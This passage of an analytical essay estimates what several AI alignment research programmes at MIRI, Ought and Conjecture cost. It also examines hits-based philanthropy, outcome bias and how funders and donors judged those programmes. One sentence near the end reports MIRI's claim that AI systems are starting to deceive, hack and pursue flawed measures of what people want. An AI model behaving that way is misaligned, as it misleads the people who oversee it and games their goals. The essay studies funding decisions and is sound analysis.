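The number of researchers is harder to establish. In 2016 Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3 million to $4 million would pay for 9 core researchers, 4 to 8 supporting researchers and other staff, or about $230,000 per researcher. Pay rose afterward, so $300,000 is a reasonable assumption for 2017 to 2020. At that rate, the undisclosed research used between 22 and 43 researcher-years, with a midpoint of about 33.

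Staff counts from tax returns include everyone who worked for any part of the year, so they are a poor basis for estimating cost per person. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists 32 employees for 2022, or a cost of about $167,000 each, but a full year of one person's work probably cost more.

### Agent foundations and the turn to policy

Agent foundations ran for longer, and its share of the budget changed more. It was MIRI's main research from 2013 to 2016, when the whole organization spent $5.1 million. This estimate counts two-thirds to all of that as spending on agent foundations, then a fifth to a third of MIRI's spending from 2017 to 2020, and a tenth to a quarter from 2021 until the team left in June 2024. That puts the program's total cost at $9.5 million to $17 million. These shares are guesses, and the last is the weakest because MIRI published little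 about how it divided its time after 2020.

Some of this work has continued with other funding. From 2024 to 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.2 million for Sam Eisenstat's research. MIRI received part of this money on behalf of his program, not for its own plans.

MIRI did not spend much less after it turned to policy. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports spending of $6.5 million in 2024, when 28 people worked there for at least part of the year. The return describes MIRI's programs as research for AI governance and public outreach, although the agent foundations team was still there for the first half of the year.

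### The cost of cognitive emulation

Conjecture's costs are the least certain. If it spent $2 million to $4 million of its known funding on its early research in 2022, it had $6 million to $8 million left for cognitive emulation and products. Critics thought a third of the staff worked on products, and excluding a third of the money for that reason lowers the estimate to between $4 million and $5.3 million. Conjecture increasingly treated the products as part of the program, and including them gives an estimate of up to $8 million.

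If Conjecture kept about 20 employees for the three years from early 2023 until it closed, its known funding would have covered only $100,000 to $133,000 per employee per year, including office space and computing. The company therefore probably had fewer employees by the end, or received money from customers or investors that is not publicly known.

| Program | Period | Estimated cost | Estimated staff or researcher-years |
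|---|---|---|---|
| Ought's trials | To February 2020 | $1.3–1.8 million | About 7 |
| MIRI's agent foundations | 2013 to June 2024 | $9.5–17 million | 40–70, at $250,000 each |
| MIRI's undisclosed research | 2017–2020 | $6.5–13 million | 22–43, at $300,000 each |
| Cognitive emulation | 2023 to March 2026 | $4–8 million | Up to 40 without product staff |

### Researchers' years

These programs used somewhere between 100 and 160 years of skilled work. Salaries understate what that time was worth. MIRI paid Soares $70,000 in 2017, when he was running the organization, and many of its researchers could have earned far more at a technology company. The pay they gave up was part of the programs' cost, but it is not recorded in any accounts.

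The programs also took years of work from a very small pool of suitable people. In 2019 a grantmaker gave Ought only a small sum because it thought Ought was shorter of suitable recruits than of money. MIRI looked for similar people. An engineer who spent three years working on a replacement for gradient descent could not study neural networks during that time, and more donations would not have supplied another engineer right away. Less was lost when people would not otherwise have worked on alignment, but nobody knows how many such people there were.

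### What else the money could have bought

The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). By the middle estimate, the money spent on MIRI's undisclosed research would have paid for more than 260 grants of that size to students, independent researchers and small projects.

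This comparison makes the alternatives look better than they were at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund gave out only $875,150 in its April 2019 round, including grants to MIRI and Ought. It could hardly have found 260 more good applicants that year. Some of MIRI's donors might also have kept their money or given it to an unrelated cause.

### Then and now

Nobody has a complete figure for yearly spending on alignment research, because the large AI companies generally do not report theirs separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list gives a sense of the growth among nonprofits. Its recommendations total about $1.8 million in 2019, $34 million in 2025 and $63 million in the 2026 round, which added Moskovitz's money to Tallinn's. The last two totals include pledges to match other donations. All three also cover policy, biological risks and other causes, so they indicate the trend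 in alignment funding better than the amount.

In 2019 MIRI alone spent more than three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees. In its 2026 round, the fund recommended more than all four programs cost over 13 years, using the high estimate of $40 million. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That is more than MIRI had spent in any year up to then.

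## Hits-based giving and what a failed grant shows

Four research programs that cost $21 million to $40 million and did not make advanced AI safe could still have been sensible bets if each had a small chance of an enormous benefit. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few very large successes make up for the failures. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving* why Open Philanthropy worked this way.

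### The case for backing long shots

Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, and he considered them equally promising. Open Philanthropy was therefore open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough.

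He also expected many of the best grants to be risky. Philanthropists don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can support ideas that companies and governments avoid. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

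Famous successes are a biased sample because people rarely write about long shots that failed. Karnofsky acknowledged this, but argued that he had not picked the donors he cited from a huge number of candidates, since they would already have been on a short list of prominent funders in their fields. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show how many of their other grants failed.

A funder looking for hits has to drop some habits that are sensible elsewhere. Karnofsky did not require strong evidence, because ideas with strong evidence have usually found other funders. He did not defer to expert opinion, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. He accepted controversy, and he did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff might avoid good grants that were hard to explain if they had to. He was willing to fund work that appealed mainly to his colleagues' friends,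 as long as staff disclosed the relationships and looked for opposing views.

Karnofsky still had staff ask how important a problem was, whether other funders neglected it and whether more money would help, and consider the best and worst plausible results. They also had to understand a field deeply or rely on someone who did. He preferred to leave decisions to a few people with that understanding and to give strong leaders money with few conditions. He thought a funder could do all this without arrogance if it admitted its doubts, took objections seriously and followed ordinary ethics.

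This approach depends heavily on trust, which is risky in a field as small as alignment, where a funder's advisers and grantees may share the same mistaken beliefs. But the usual alternative, a committee of reviewers, has its own bias. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of biomedical researchers, points out that science agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. When scores are averaged, a proposal with 10, 10 and 2 loses to one with three 8s. *Peer review* (2022), an experiment with mock reviews, found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

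### The arithmetic of twenty grants

Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $5 million, and each has a 5% chance of producing a result worth $400 million. The grants cost $100 million, and their average return is

20 × 0.05 × $400 million = $400 million

This is four times what they cost. But the chance that all twenty fail is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

There is a 38% chance of exactly one success and a 26% chance of two or more. Although the strategy is excellent, more than a third of funders who followed it would spend $100 million without a single success. A funder would need to make 59 grants, costing $295 million, to bring the chance of total failure below 5%.

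The strategy also depends on estimates of each grant's chance of success, which are hard to check. A $5 million grant breaks even when its chance of success is 1.25%. If the real chance is 1% instead of 5%, the twenty grants return only 80 cents per dollar on average, and there is an 82% chance that all of them fail. A funder's lack of successes could therefore be due to bad luck or bad judgment.

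The calculation also assumes that a failed grant does no harm. In a discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a commenter objected that venture capital is a misleading comparison because shareholders in a failed company can lose only what they invested, while a failed grant could intensify competition between AI labs or pay for a dangerous experiment. If each grant in the example also had a 4% chance of doing $400 million in damage, its average benefit would fall from $20 million to $4 million, less than it cost. The objection applies to alignment research, since MIRI feared that its discoveries might help people build more powerful AI.

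### What a run of failures shows

Failures should still change a funder's mind, but slowly. Suppose a funder does not know whether its grants succeed 10% of the time or 1% of the time, and considers both equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the higher rate is correct is

0.9^n / (0.9^n + 0.99^n)

The table also gives the average value of the next $5 million grant, again with a success worth $400 million.

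| Failures in a row | Chance that the success rate is 10% | Average value of the next grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $22 million |
| 3 | 43% | $19.4 million |
| 10 | 28% | $14 million |
| 20 | 13% | $8.7 million |
| 38 | 3% | $4.9 million |

Three failures are only weak evidence about which rate is correct, because they are likely at either one. Twenty are strong evidence for the lower rate, but the next grant still looks worth making. A success is far more informative than a failure. If the first grant succeeds, the chance that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to 91%.

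Ought, MIRI and Conjecture are only three programs, too few to show whether funding unusual alignment research is a bad idea. Someone who expected one in ten such programs to succeed should be only a little less confident in that estimate after seeing all three fail.

### Why alignment grants are hard to score

In the example, every success is worth $400 million, but there is no agreed way to value alignment research. Nobody can measure how much a group lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and researchers disagree enormously about how large that chance was to begin with.

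Alignment funders also make few large grants, and many of those are renewals. Open Philanthropy made four general support grants to MIRI, but they were not four separate tests of its judgment, because mostly the same people spent the money on related ideas.

Different groups can also fail for the same reason. Suppose all twenty grants in the example depend on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. The average return is still four times the cost, but the chance that all twenty fail rises from 36% to 56%. Similarly, Ought and Conjecture both needed readable AI systems to keep up with opaque ones, so the success of training on outcomes hurt them both.

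The results may also arrive too late to help. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge. A forecast that a mathematical idea will matter to AI developers in twenty years has the same problem. If the group also keeps its results secret, as MIRI did, outsiders may never be able to check the forecast.

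Even a funder that reviews its grants closely can be unsure how much good they did. In 2015 Open Philanthropy put $1,186,000 into a program run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The program funded 37 AI safety projects. About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy thought that around eight might not have happened without its money. Six of these seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. The program had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, but Open Philanthropy could not say how much good it had done or how much of that to credit to its own grant. It had also become more worried that some applicants would present work they were doing anyway as safety research.

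### A good decision can turn out badly

A man of 55 has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His doctor decides to operate. Whether the man lives or dies does not change how sensible the decision was, because the doctor could not have known the outcome.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the decisions in this case and 14 similar ones from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

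Four more experiments found the same bias. In one, 40 students rated people who chose between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated a man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also gave lower ratings to people who chose the safer option if the gamble they had turned down would have paid off. Funders can expect to be judged in a similar way when a group they reasonably rejected goes on to succeed.

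In the last experiment, the people who lost had made the better decision. Students in a class on decision making imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, with each red card winning each of them $20. The partner drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colors, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, since a red card suggested that the unknown deck held many more. But 13 of the 29 students whose partner won became more willing to let the partner choose again, and only one became less willing. Among the 29 whose partner lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

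The original experiments were small, but the effect also appeared in a much larger one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between ratings for success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It remained even among people who said outcomes should not count.

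Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however. Baron and Hershey told their participants the odds, but outsiders rarely know what a funder knew when it made a grant, so to them a failure is some evidence that the odds were poor. Outcomes can also correct a person's estimates over a series of similar decisions, as in the table of failures above. Neither point makes a single failed grant strong evidence of a bad decision.

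### When "it was a long shot" excuses everything

A funder can also make the opposite mistake and excuse every failure as an unlucky long shot. In the earlier table, the next grant stops looking worthwhile only after 38 failures in a row, which would have cost $190 million. If a success were worth $500 million instead of $400 million, even a 1% success rate would cover the cost, and no number of failures would be a reason to stop. People who think alignment research might prevent human extinction can easily justify a much larger figure.

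Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is more cautious on this point than the Karnofsky essay it replaced. It says staff estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favor less risky grants. Coefficient Giving still does not require strong evidence, but says it will not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. Research meant to clarify concepts would have difficulty meeting that requirement. Coefficient Giving also lists bets that have not succeeded so far, including work on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

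One remedy is to write down forecasts before making a grant. Before Ought's trials with music reviews, for example, a funder could have recorded a 40% chance that, within a year, judges would side with the honest expert at least 80% of the time. If the judges fell short, nobody could later claim to have expected that result all along.

Open Philanthropy made its first written forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. By March 2022, it had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 were due and it had scored 743. Its Brier score was 0.217. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0.217 is only somewhat better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always forecasting 50%. According to Coefficient Giving, staff were reasonably good at judging probabilities,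 but they were overconfident when they gave 90% or more.

These forecasts can reveal careless optimism about a grant's next few years, but not about its ultimate value. Only 13% extended four or more years ahead. The person who wrote a forecast usually also scored it, so some scores may be too generous.

Milestones make forecasts more useful if a group agrees in advance which result would lead it to end the work. Soares's 2019 forecast of exciting results "reasonably soon" was too vague to serve as a milestone. If it had included a date and described the results, donors could have judged for themselves whether the research had failed.

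A funder can also pay in stages. Suppose it gives each $5 million project $1 million at first and the other $4 million only if the project passes a test. If all the projects that would succeed pass the test, along with a quarter of the others, the average cost per project falls to about $2.2 million. The average benefit stays at $20 million, so each dollar does more than twice as much good.

Real tests make mistakes, though. If the test also rejects half of the projects that would have succeeded, the average benefit falls to $10 million. Each dollar still buys slightly more than it would without the test, but the net gain per project drops from $15 million to about $8 million. A funder with more good applicants than money might accept this, but it is a bad trade when good projects are scarce, as grantmakers often believed they were in the early years of alignment research.

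Funders should also give credit for useful partial results. Sparse autoencoders were useful even though Conjecture abandoned the program that helped start work on them. But almost any group can find something useful in its work after the fact, so a good test is whether people outside the group have used it. Other laboratories clearly used sparse autoencoders.

### How some long shots turned out

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) checked how two rounds of the fund's grants, many of them speculative, had done after at least two years. He left out five because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23.

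| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. But 11 of the 23 grants in his table (48%) did at least as well as expected, and the rate would be 74% if all six unclear grants also succeeded.

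These figures cannot show whether hits-based giving worked, because Sempere did not estimate how much good each project had done, and one enormous success could justify the whole portfolio when a dozen modest ones might not. He also relied mostly on quick online searches by one person. When he followed up on some grants with little trace online, he found that a few had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. His most practical finding was that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. The rounds included the fund's grants to Ought and MIRI, but he published individual judgments on only two grantees, a maker of videos about AI alignment and a community center in Moscow.

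A larger study compared two ways of funding biologists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically paid for a specific project for three years and was unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose "people, not projects", usually supported them for at least five years, and was lenient at the first review. Anyone it dropped received two more years of money while looking for other funding.

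*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who depended mainly on ordinary grants. After excluding scientists with no good match and adjusting for earlier achievements, it estimates that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that got fewer citations than anything they had published before their appointment.

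HHMI scientists did about as well as the comparison group for the first three years and pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged them after the length of a typical NIH grant would have seen no benefit. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". This is an argument against strict early milestones and for giving groups like Ought longer than the two years its trials with human participants lasted.

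The comparison has limits. HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. It also gave them generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Azoulay and colleagues warned that the results might not apply to less exceptional scientists. HHMI combined patience with demanding feedback, including annual meetings and reviews by leading outside experts. MIRI's researchers had similar freedom between 2017 and 2020 but very little outside criticism, so the study only weakly supports the way MIRI worked.

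Other evidence suggests that ordinary science funding discourages risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied more than 100,000 NIH grants and measured risk in four ways, such as whether scientists had moved away from their earlier work. By every measure, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the difference was larger for new investigators. This does not prove that NIH should have renewed more of them, since some risky projects deserve to end. Azoulay (2023) proposed that NIH test changes to its review process in randomized trials. Alignment funders make too few large grants for such a trial, but they could try one with small grants.

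### Judging a failed grant

When a grant fails, five questions help separate a reasonable bet from a mistake.

| Question | Sign of a reasonable bet | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What did the funder expect? | It wrote down the odds and the possible benefit beforehand | It called the grant a long shot only after it failed |
| Had anyone predicted the problem? | The funder had considered the objection and had an answer | The funder had ignored the objection |
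| Could the work have counted against the idea? | The group had named a result that would make it stop | Any result would have been a reason to continue |
| Can others use what the group learned? | They have its results, or know what failed and why | Only the group knows |
| How did similar grants do? | A few large successes pay for the failures | Failures pile up, but the funder's estimates stay the same |

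The last question is the best test of a funder, but in alignment it may take decades to answer. People can answer the first three much sooner if the funder publishes what it wrote at the time. The fourth depends mainly on the group, and MIRI's undisclosed research does badly on it even if the original bet was excellent.

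## How funders read the outcomes

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 even though it thought MIRI's main research had made limited progress and was less promising than other work it could fund. It explained this grant at much greater length than any of its later grants to MIRI or Ought, because it and other donors had found MIRI hard to assess.

### Five results and a hundred hours

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months for review. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics, and one with programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might achieve. Its technical advisors Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei divided up the four written results, and two of them read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside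 opinions. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One reviewer, however, was impressed by a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that checks proofs, and thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The advisors compared the combined output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and expected a supervised student to do substantially better. They generally did not think solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe.

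Even one of MIRI's critics thought the comparison with a student was unfair, because the reviewers had seen only a selection of the work. A donor objected to the selection for a different reason, which was that a funder who looks only at good papers by new hires may miss a decline in what the founders produce.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. Soares had estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call one of the papers good, and a 20% chance for another. He later explained that these two papers took simple approaches to uncertainty about mathematics, and that one of the proofs had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing that the two approaches conflicted, which helped lead to logical induction. He said the reviewers had judged how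 hard the proofs were, and he blamed a miscommunication for the choice of papers. The critic replied that Dewey had worked with MIRI before and still was not convinced after 100 hours, and that a simpler explanation was that the research was not very good.

If MIRI's prediction about the reviewers was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence against its research, but donors also had very little else to go on. To use invented numbers, suppose a valuable program would get poor reviews 80% of the time and a worthless one 95% of the time. Poor reviews would lower an undecided person's estimate that the program is valuable only from 50% to 46%, while good reviews would raise it to 80%.

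### Reasons for giving anyway

Open Philanthropy doubted its own verdict on MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its research. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic of them about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field, and it hoped that MIRI's new work on machine learning would turn out better.

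Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to recognize what MIRI had already done. Its advisors and decision-makers broadly agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the alignment problem early and in detail, since at least 2001. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organizations get started in ways Open Philanthropy would not have predicted, and Open Philanthropy thought this might happen again. A smaller consideration was the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

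Besides its doubts about the mathematics, the funder thought MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment. It also worried that only one staff member, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year could be justified, and chose an amount to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to meet all of MIRI's funding needs.

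Open Philanthropy's grant may have led other donors to give less. Four days before the end of a fundraiser in 2016, Soares reported that MIRI had raised about $384,000, perhaps 35% to 60% of what he would have expected from earlier years. He worried that donors thought Open Philanthropy would now meet MIRI's funding needs, or that they had read its decision as advice to give less. He had no evidence for either explanation. If the grant did discourage other donors, it increased MIRI's budget by less than the amount of the grant.

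### One enthusiastic reader

In 2016, Open Philanthropy expected that within about two years it would want a stronger case for MIRI's research. Part of that case came sooner, when a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

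The funder's advisors were still skeptical of MIRI's research on balance, but the funder was now much more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Because the funder was looking for rare successes, that chance mattered more than the average opinion. The funder had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so a larger grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. In October 2017 it raised its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

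One enthusiast is weaker evidence when a funder has asked many people. In the invented example, a worthless program wins over each reader 5% of the time. If ten readers judge it independently, at least one will like it 40% of the time, compared with 89% for a valuable program. Finding at least one enthusiast among the ten therefore raises the chance that the program is valuable from 50% to 69%, whereas it would rise to 80% if the funder had asked only one reader and that reader liked it. The actual review was better evidence in one respect, because it concerned MIRI's strongest result, which the outside reviewers had not seen in 2016. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make such a grant based on one review.

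The same critic had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next verdict on MIRI would not be more favorable. After losing, the critic accepted that MIRI was probably doing better than expected. The winner had the money sent to MIRI.

The review praised agent foundations, but MIRI had already begun to shift its main effort to new research, most of which it soon kept private. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could spend the money on either. As a result, MIRI's main work over the following three years was not the work that had impressed the reviewer.

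### A forecast about deep learning

In 2016 the advisors strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if developers built "transformative AI" within 20 years through deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" to mean AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution. The 20 years end in 2036, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

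Its condition now looks likely to be met. Deep learning produced today's leading AI systems, which already do a growing share of research, including AI research. The advisors' conclusion has held up too, since no developer is known to have used agent foundations to align one of these systems.

This counts in the advisors' favor, but less than it might seem. They said only what would follow if deep learning got there by 2036, not that it would. MIRI also agreed with much of this, and turned to new research in 2017 partly because it thought AI might arrive before its mathematics was ready. MIRI and the advisors disagreed mainly about whether anyone could make powerful neural networks safe, which the forecast did not address. But the advisors did identify the main practical obstacle to agent foundations while there was still time to act on it.

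### A committee with doubts about its own oversight

By 2019 a committee, rather than a single program officer, decided how much MIRI should get. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisors who read material from several organizations, discussed it, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget. They could also vote to save part of the budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

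Suppose five members vote on the size of a group's grant, and their votes are $0, $2 million, $4 million, $6 million and $18 million. The average is $6 million, although three of the five wanted to give $4 million or less. Averaging lets one person with high hopes for a group raise its grant considerably, whereas a majority vote would ignore how strongly that person feels. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgment and keep its hits-based approach.

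Another reason for the committee was the funder's concern about its own oversight of grantees. In September 2019 the funder wrote that it struggled to understand its largest grantees in the effective altruism community well enough, given how much of their money it provided. It added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations had been deeper than they were. This matters because a small donor who cannot see a group's research may reasonably take a large grant as a sign that someone else has seen it.

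The committee set the size of MIRI's grants in 2019 and 2020. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against had not changed much and referred readers to its earlier accounts. For 2019, it listed alignment research, workshops, a summer fellowship and internships among MIRI's plans. It did not assess the undisclosed research in either announcement. Its staff may have known more privately, but the public reasons for its largest grant to MIRI were based on a review of older work.

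Open Philanthropy's last known grant to MIRI for general support was in 2020. The lack of later grants does not show that Open Philanthropy lost faith after Soares called the research a failure. MIRI received its large cryptocurrency gifts in spring 2021, and by late that year it had about $30 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly five years at its planned rate of spending. The committee ended in February 2022, and two grantmaking teams took over its work.

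### Ought and trust in one adviser

The case for Ought was much shorter. In 2018, Open Philanthropy cited Christiano's enthusiasm and its own view that research on amplification was important and neglected. It also noted that Stuhlmüller had built prototypes and given talks, that Ought was connected with Noah Goodman of Stanford, and that a startup accelerator had accepted Ought. The funder called these "minor indications" that Ought was well run and had a reasonable chance of success.

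Christiano was a sensible person to ask because he had invented much of the theory that Ought wanted to test, and could judge better than almost anyone whether an experiment was faithful to it. But he was also more likely than an outsider to think the theory promising, which made his opinion a poor substitute for an independent review. Open Philanthropy had asked eight outside reviewers about MIRI, but its explanation of the Ought grant mentions no outside reviewers.

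The later grants came with even less explanation. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy said little more than that Ought worked on factored cognition and that this was relevant to alignment. When the committee set the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy again wrote that its view of the pros and cons had not changed much. Ought had by then ended its trials with human participants, but Open Philanthropy did not mention their results in the announcement. Readers could not tell whether it found the trials encouraging or inconclusive, or was mainly funding Ought's next work.

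Such short explanations were not unusual. In 2022 Open Philanthropy announced a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research, another alignment group, in two sentences. Its long account of MIRI in 2016 was the exception.

No later Open Philanthropy grant to Ought is known, but again this reveals little, because Ought had other supporters and may not have asked for one. Some of those supporters clearly accepted its change of direction. The Future Fund paid specifically for Elicit in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept giving Ought general support until the year of the spin-off. These grants show that Elicit appealed to funders, but not what the funders thought of factored cognition.

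### What investors were buying

Investors and donors can judge the same project differently. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that investors largely agree on profit as the goal, whereas a nonprofit project can be an enormous success by one person's values and achieve little by another's. Elicit's investors, for example, can judge it by its customers and share price, but a donor who wanted to find out whether splitting questions into smaller ones makes AI safer still has no answer.

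Conjecture's investors put in most of their money in 2022, before the company announced cognitive emulation in February 2023. They were backing its founders and a broader plan, so the closure in 2026 does not show that they misjudged cognitive emulation in particular. No later funding round is known. Investors may have declined to put in more, or Conjecture may not have asked. If Conjecture closed without paying them back, they lost money whether or not its technical ideas were good.

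### A donor who stopped giving

Secrecy was a problem for donors who relied on published work. In 2017 Larks, a donor who wrote yearly comparisons of AI safety charities, called MIRI a "long-shot bet" on a particular view of the future, but "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right. In 2018 Larks stopped donating to MIRI after many years of support. MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and Larks did not feel able to give in good faith without knowing more. Larks also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves. Larks wrote the decision in a simple letter-swapping code so that readers could make up their own minds first.

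The reviewer thought MIRI could be right to keep its research secret. If donors refuse to fund secret research, they give researchers a financial incentive to reveal dangerous ideas. But if they fund anyone who claims to have important secrets, they invite fraud. A group might also publish nothing because it has found nothing, because it enjoys believing its secrets are exciting, or because it is doing something wrong. The reviewer had no way to tell which explanation was true.

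Large donors could have read the secret work and vouched for it, but the reviewer saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, but its doubts about its own oversight suggest that small donors could not safely treat its grants as a guarantee. The reviewer also planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already finished. This avoids predicting success, but it does not pay salaries while the work is under way.

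In 2019 the reviewer again gave nothing to MIRI and planned to donate to Ought, shortly before Ought ended its trials. MIRI had reported slower progress than expected that year, but the reviewer gave this little weight because some groups describe themselves more optimistically than others. A commenter thought an unflattering report deserved more trust than a glowing one. Soares called the research a failure a year later, which lends the commenter some support.

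That announcement barely changed the reviewer's opinion of MIRI, because the reviewer had never given MIRI much credit for the secret program. This way of judging secret research is consistent, and it protected the reviewer from disappointment, but it would also have given MIRI little credit if the research had been going well.

### Two kinds of donor

MIRI faced similar questions during its 2025 fundraiser. A reader who wanted a list of its outputs and budgets suggested that MIRI could at least say what type of project each secret one was, how many hours it had taken and whether it was still active. Sabien answered that fear of spreading dangerous ideas was not the main reason MIRI had no full list. He said MIRI was really asking only one of two kinds of donor for money.

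MIRI wanted donors who would pay for experiments that might fail, and thought that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give it less. It repeated a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can show the value of their work within an hour, which is why the colleague had a salary instead of wages.

The reader objected that other charities also try unusual projects and change their plans, yet still tell donors what worked and how they know. This is a good objection, because funders who are willing to accept failure still need to know how often a group fails. Venture capitalists, for example, expect most of their companies to fail but still look at the accounts.

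Sabien, who said he was speaking only for himself, defended the failed research push of "2020/2021" as the right bet. He described it as an ambitious project involving many people, based on a speculative idea that might have been amazing.

These dates do not match MIRI's earlier account. In December 2020, Soares announced that the research begun in 2017 had failed. Sabien may have meant the end of that program, since MIRI's staff was at its largest in 2020, or he may have meant a later attempt. Donors who want to learn from the failure cannot tell from the exchange which program he meant.

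Sabien concluded that projects needed someone with a clear vision who took responsibility for them, and that small, clear projects worked out more often than large, vague ones. He also said that MIRI's staff seemed "pretty calibrated" about projects' chances of success, meaning that projects succeeded about as often as the staff predicted. This would be the most useful fact for the donors he wanted, but MIRI has not published the forecasts needed to check it. He admitted that he could not offer comparisons to help outsiders judge future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done before.

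Another commenter thought MIRI's poor prediction record was a fair reason to doubt the institution. Sabien replied that MIRI had been warning for years about deception, hacking and systems that pursue flawed measures of what people want, and that these warnings were coming true. Both can be right, because foreseeing a problem takes different skills from solving it. MIRI's record as a critic of AI development is more relevant to its present work than its research record, but a donor also needs to know whether it is good at campaigning.

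### Four ways to read the failures

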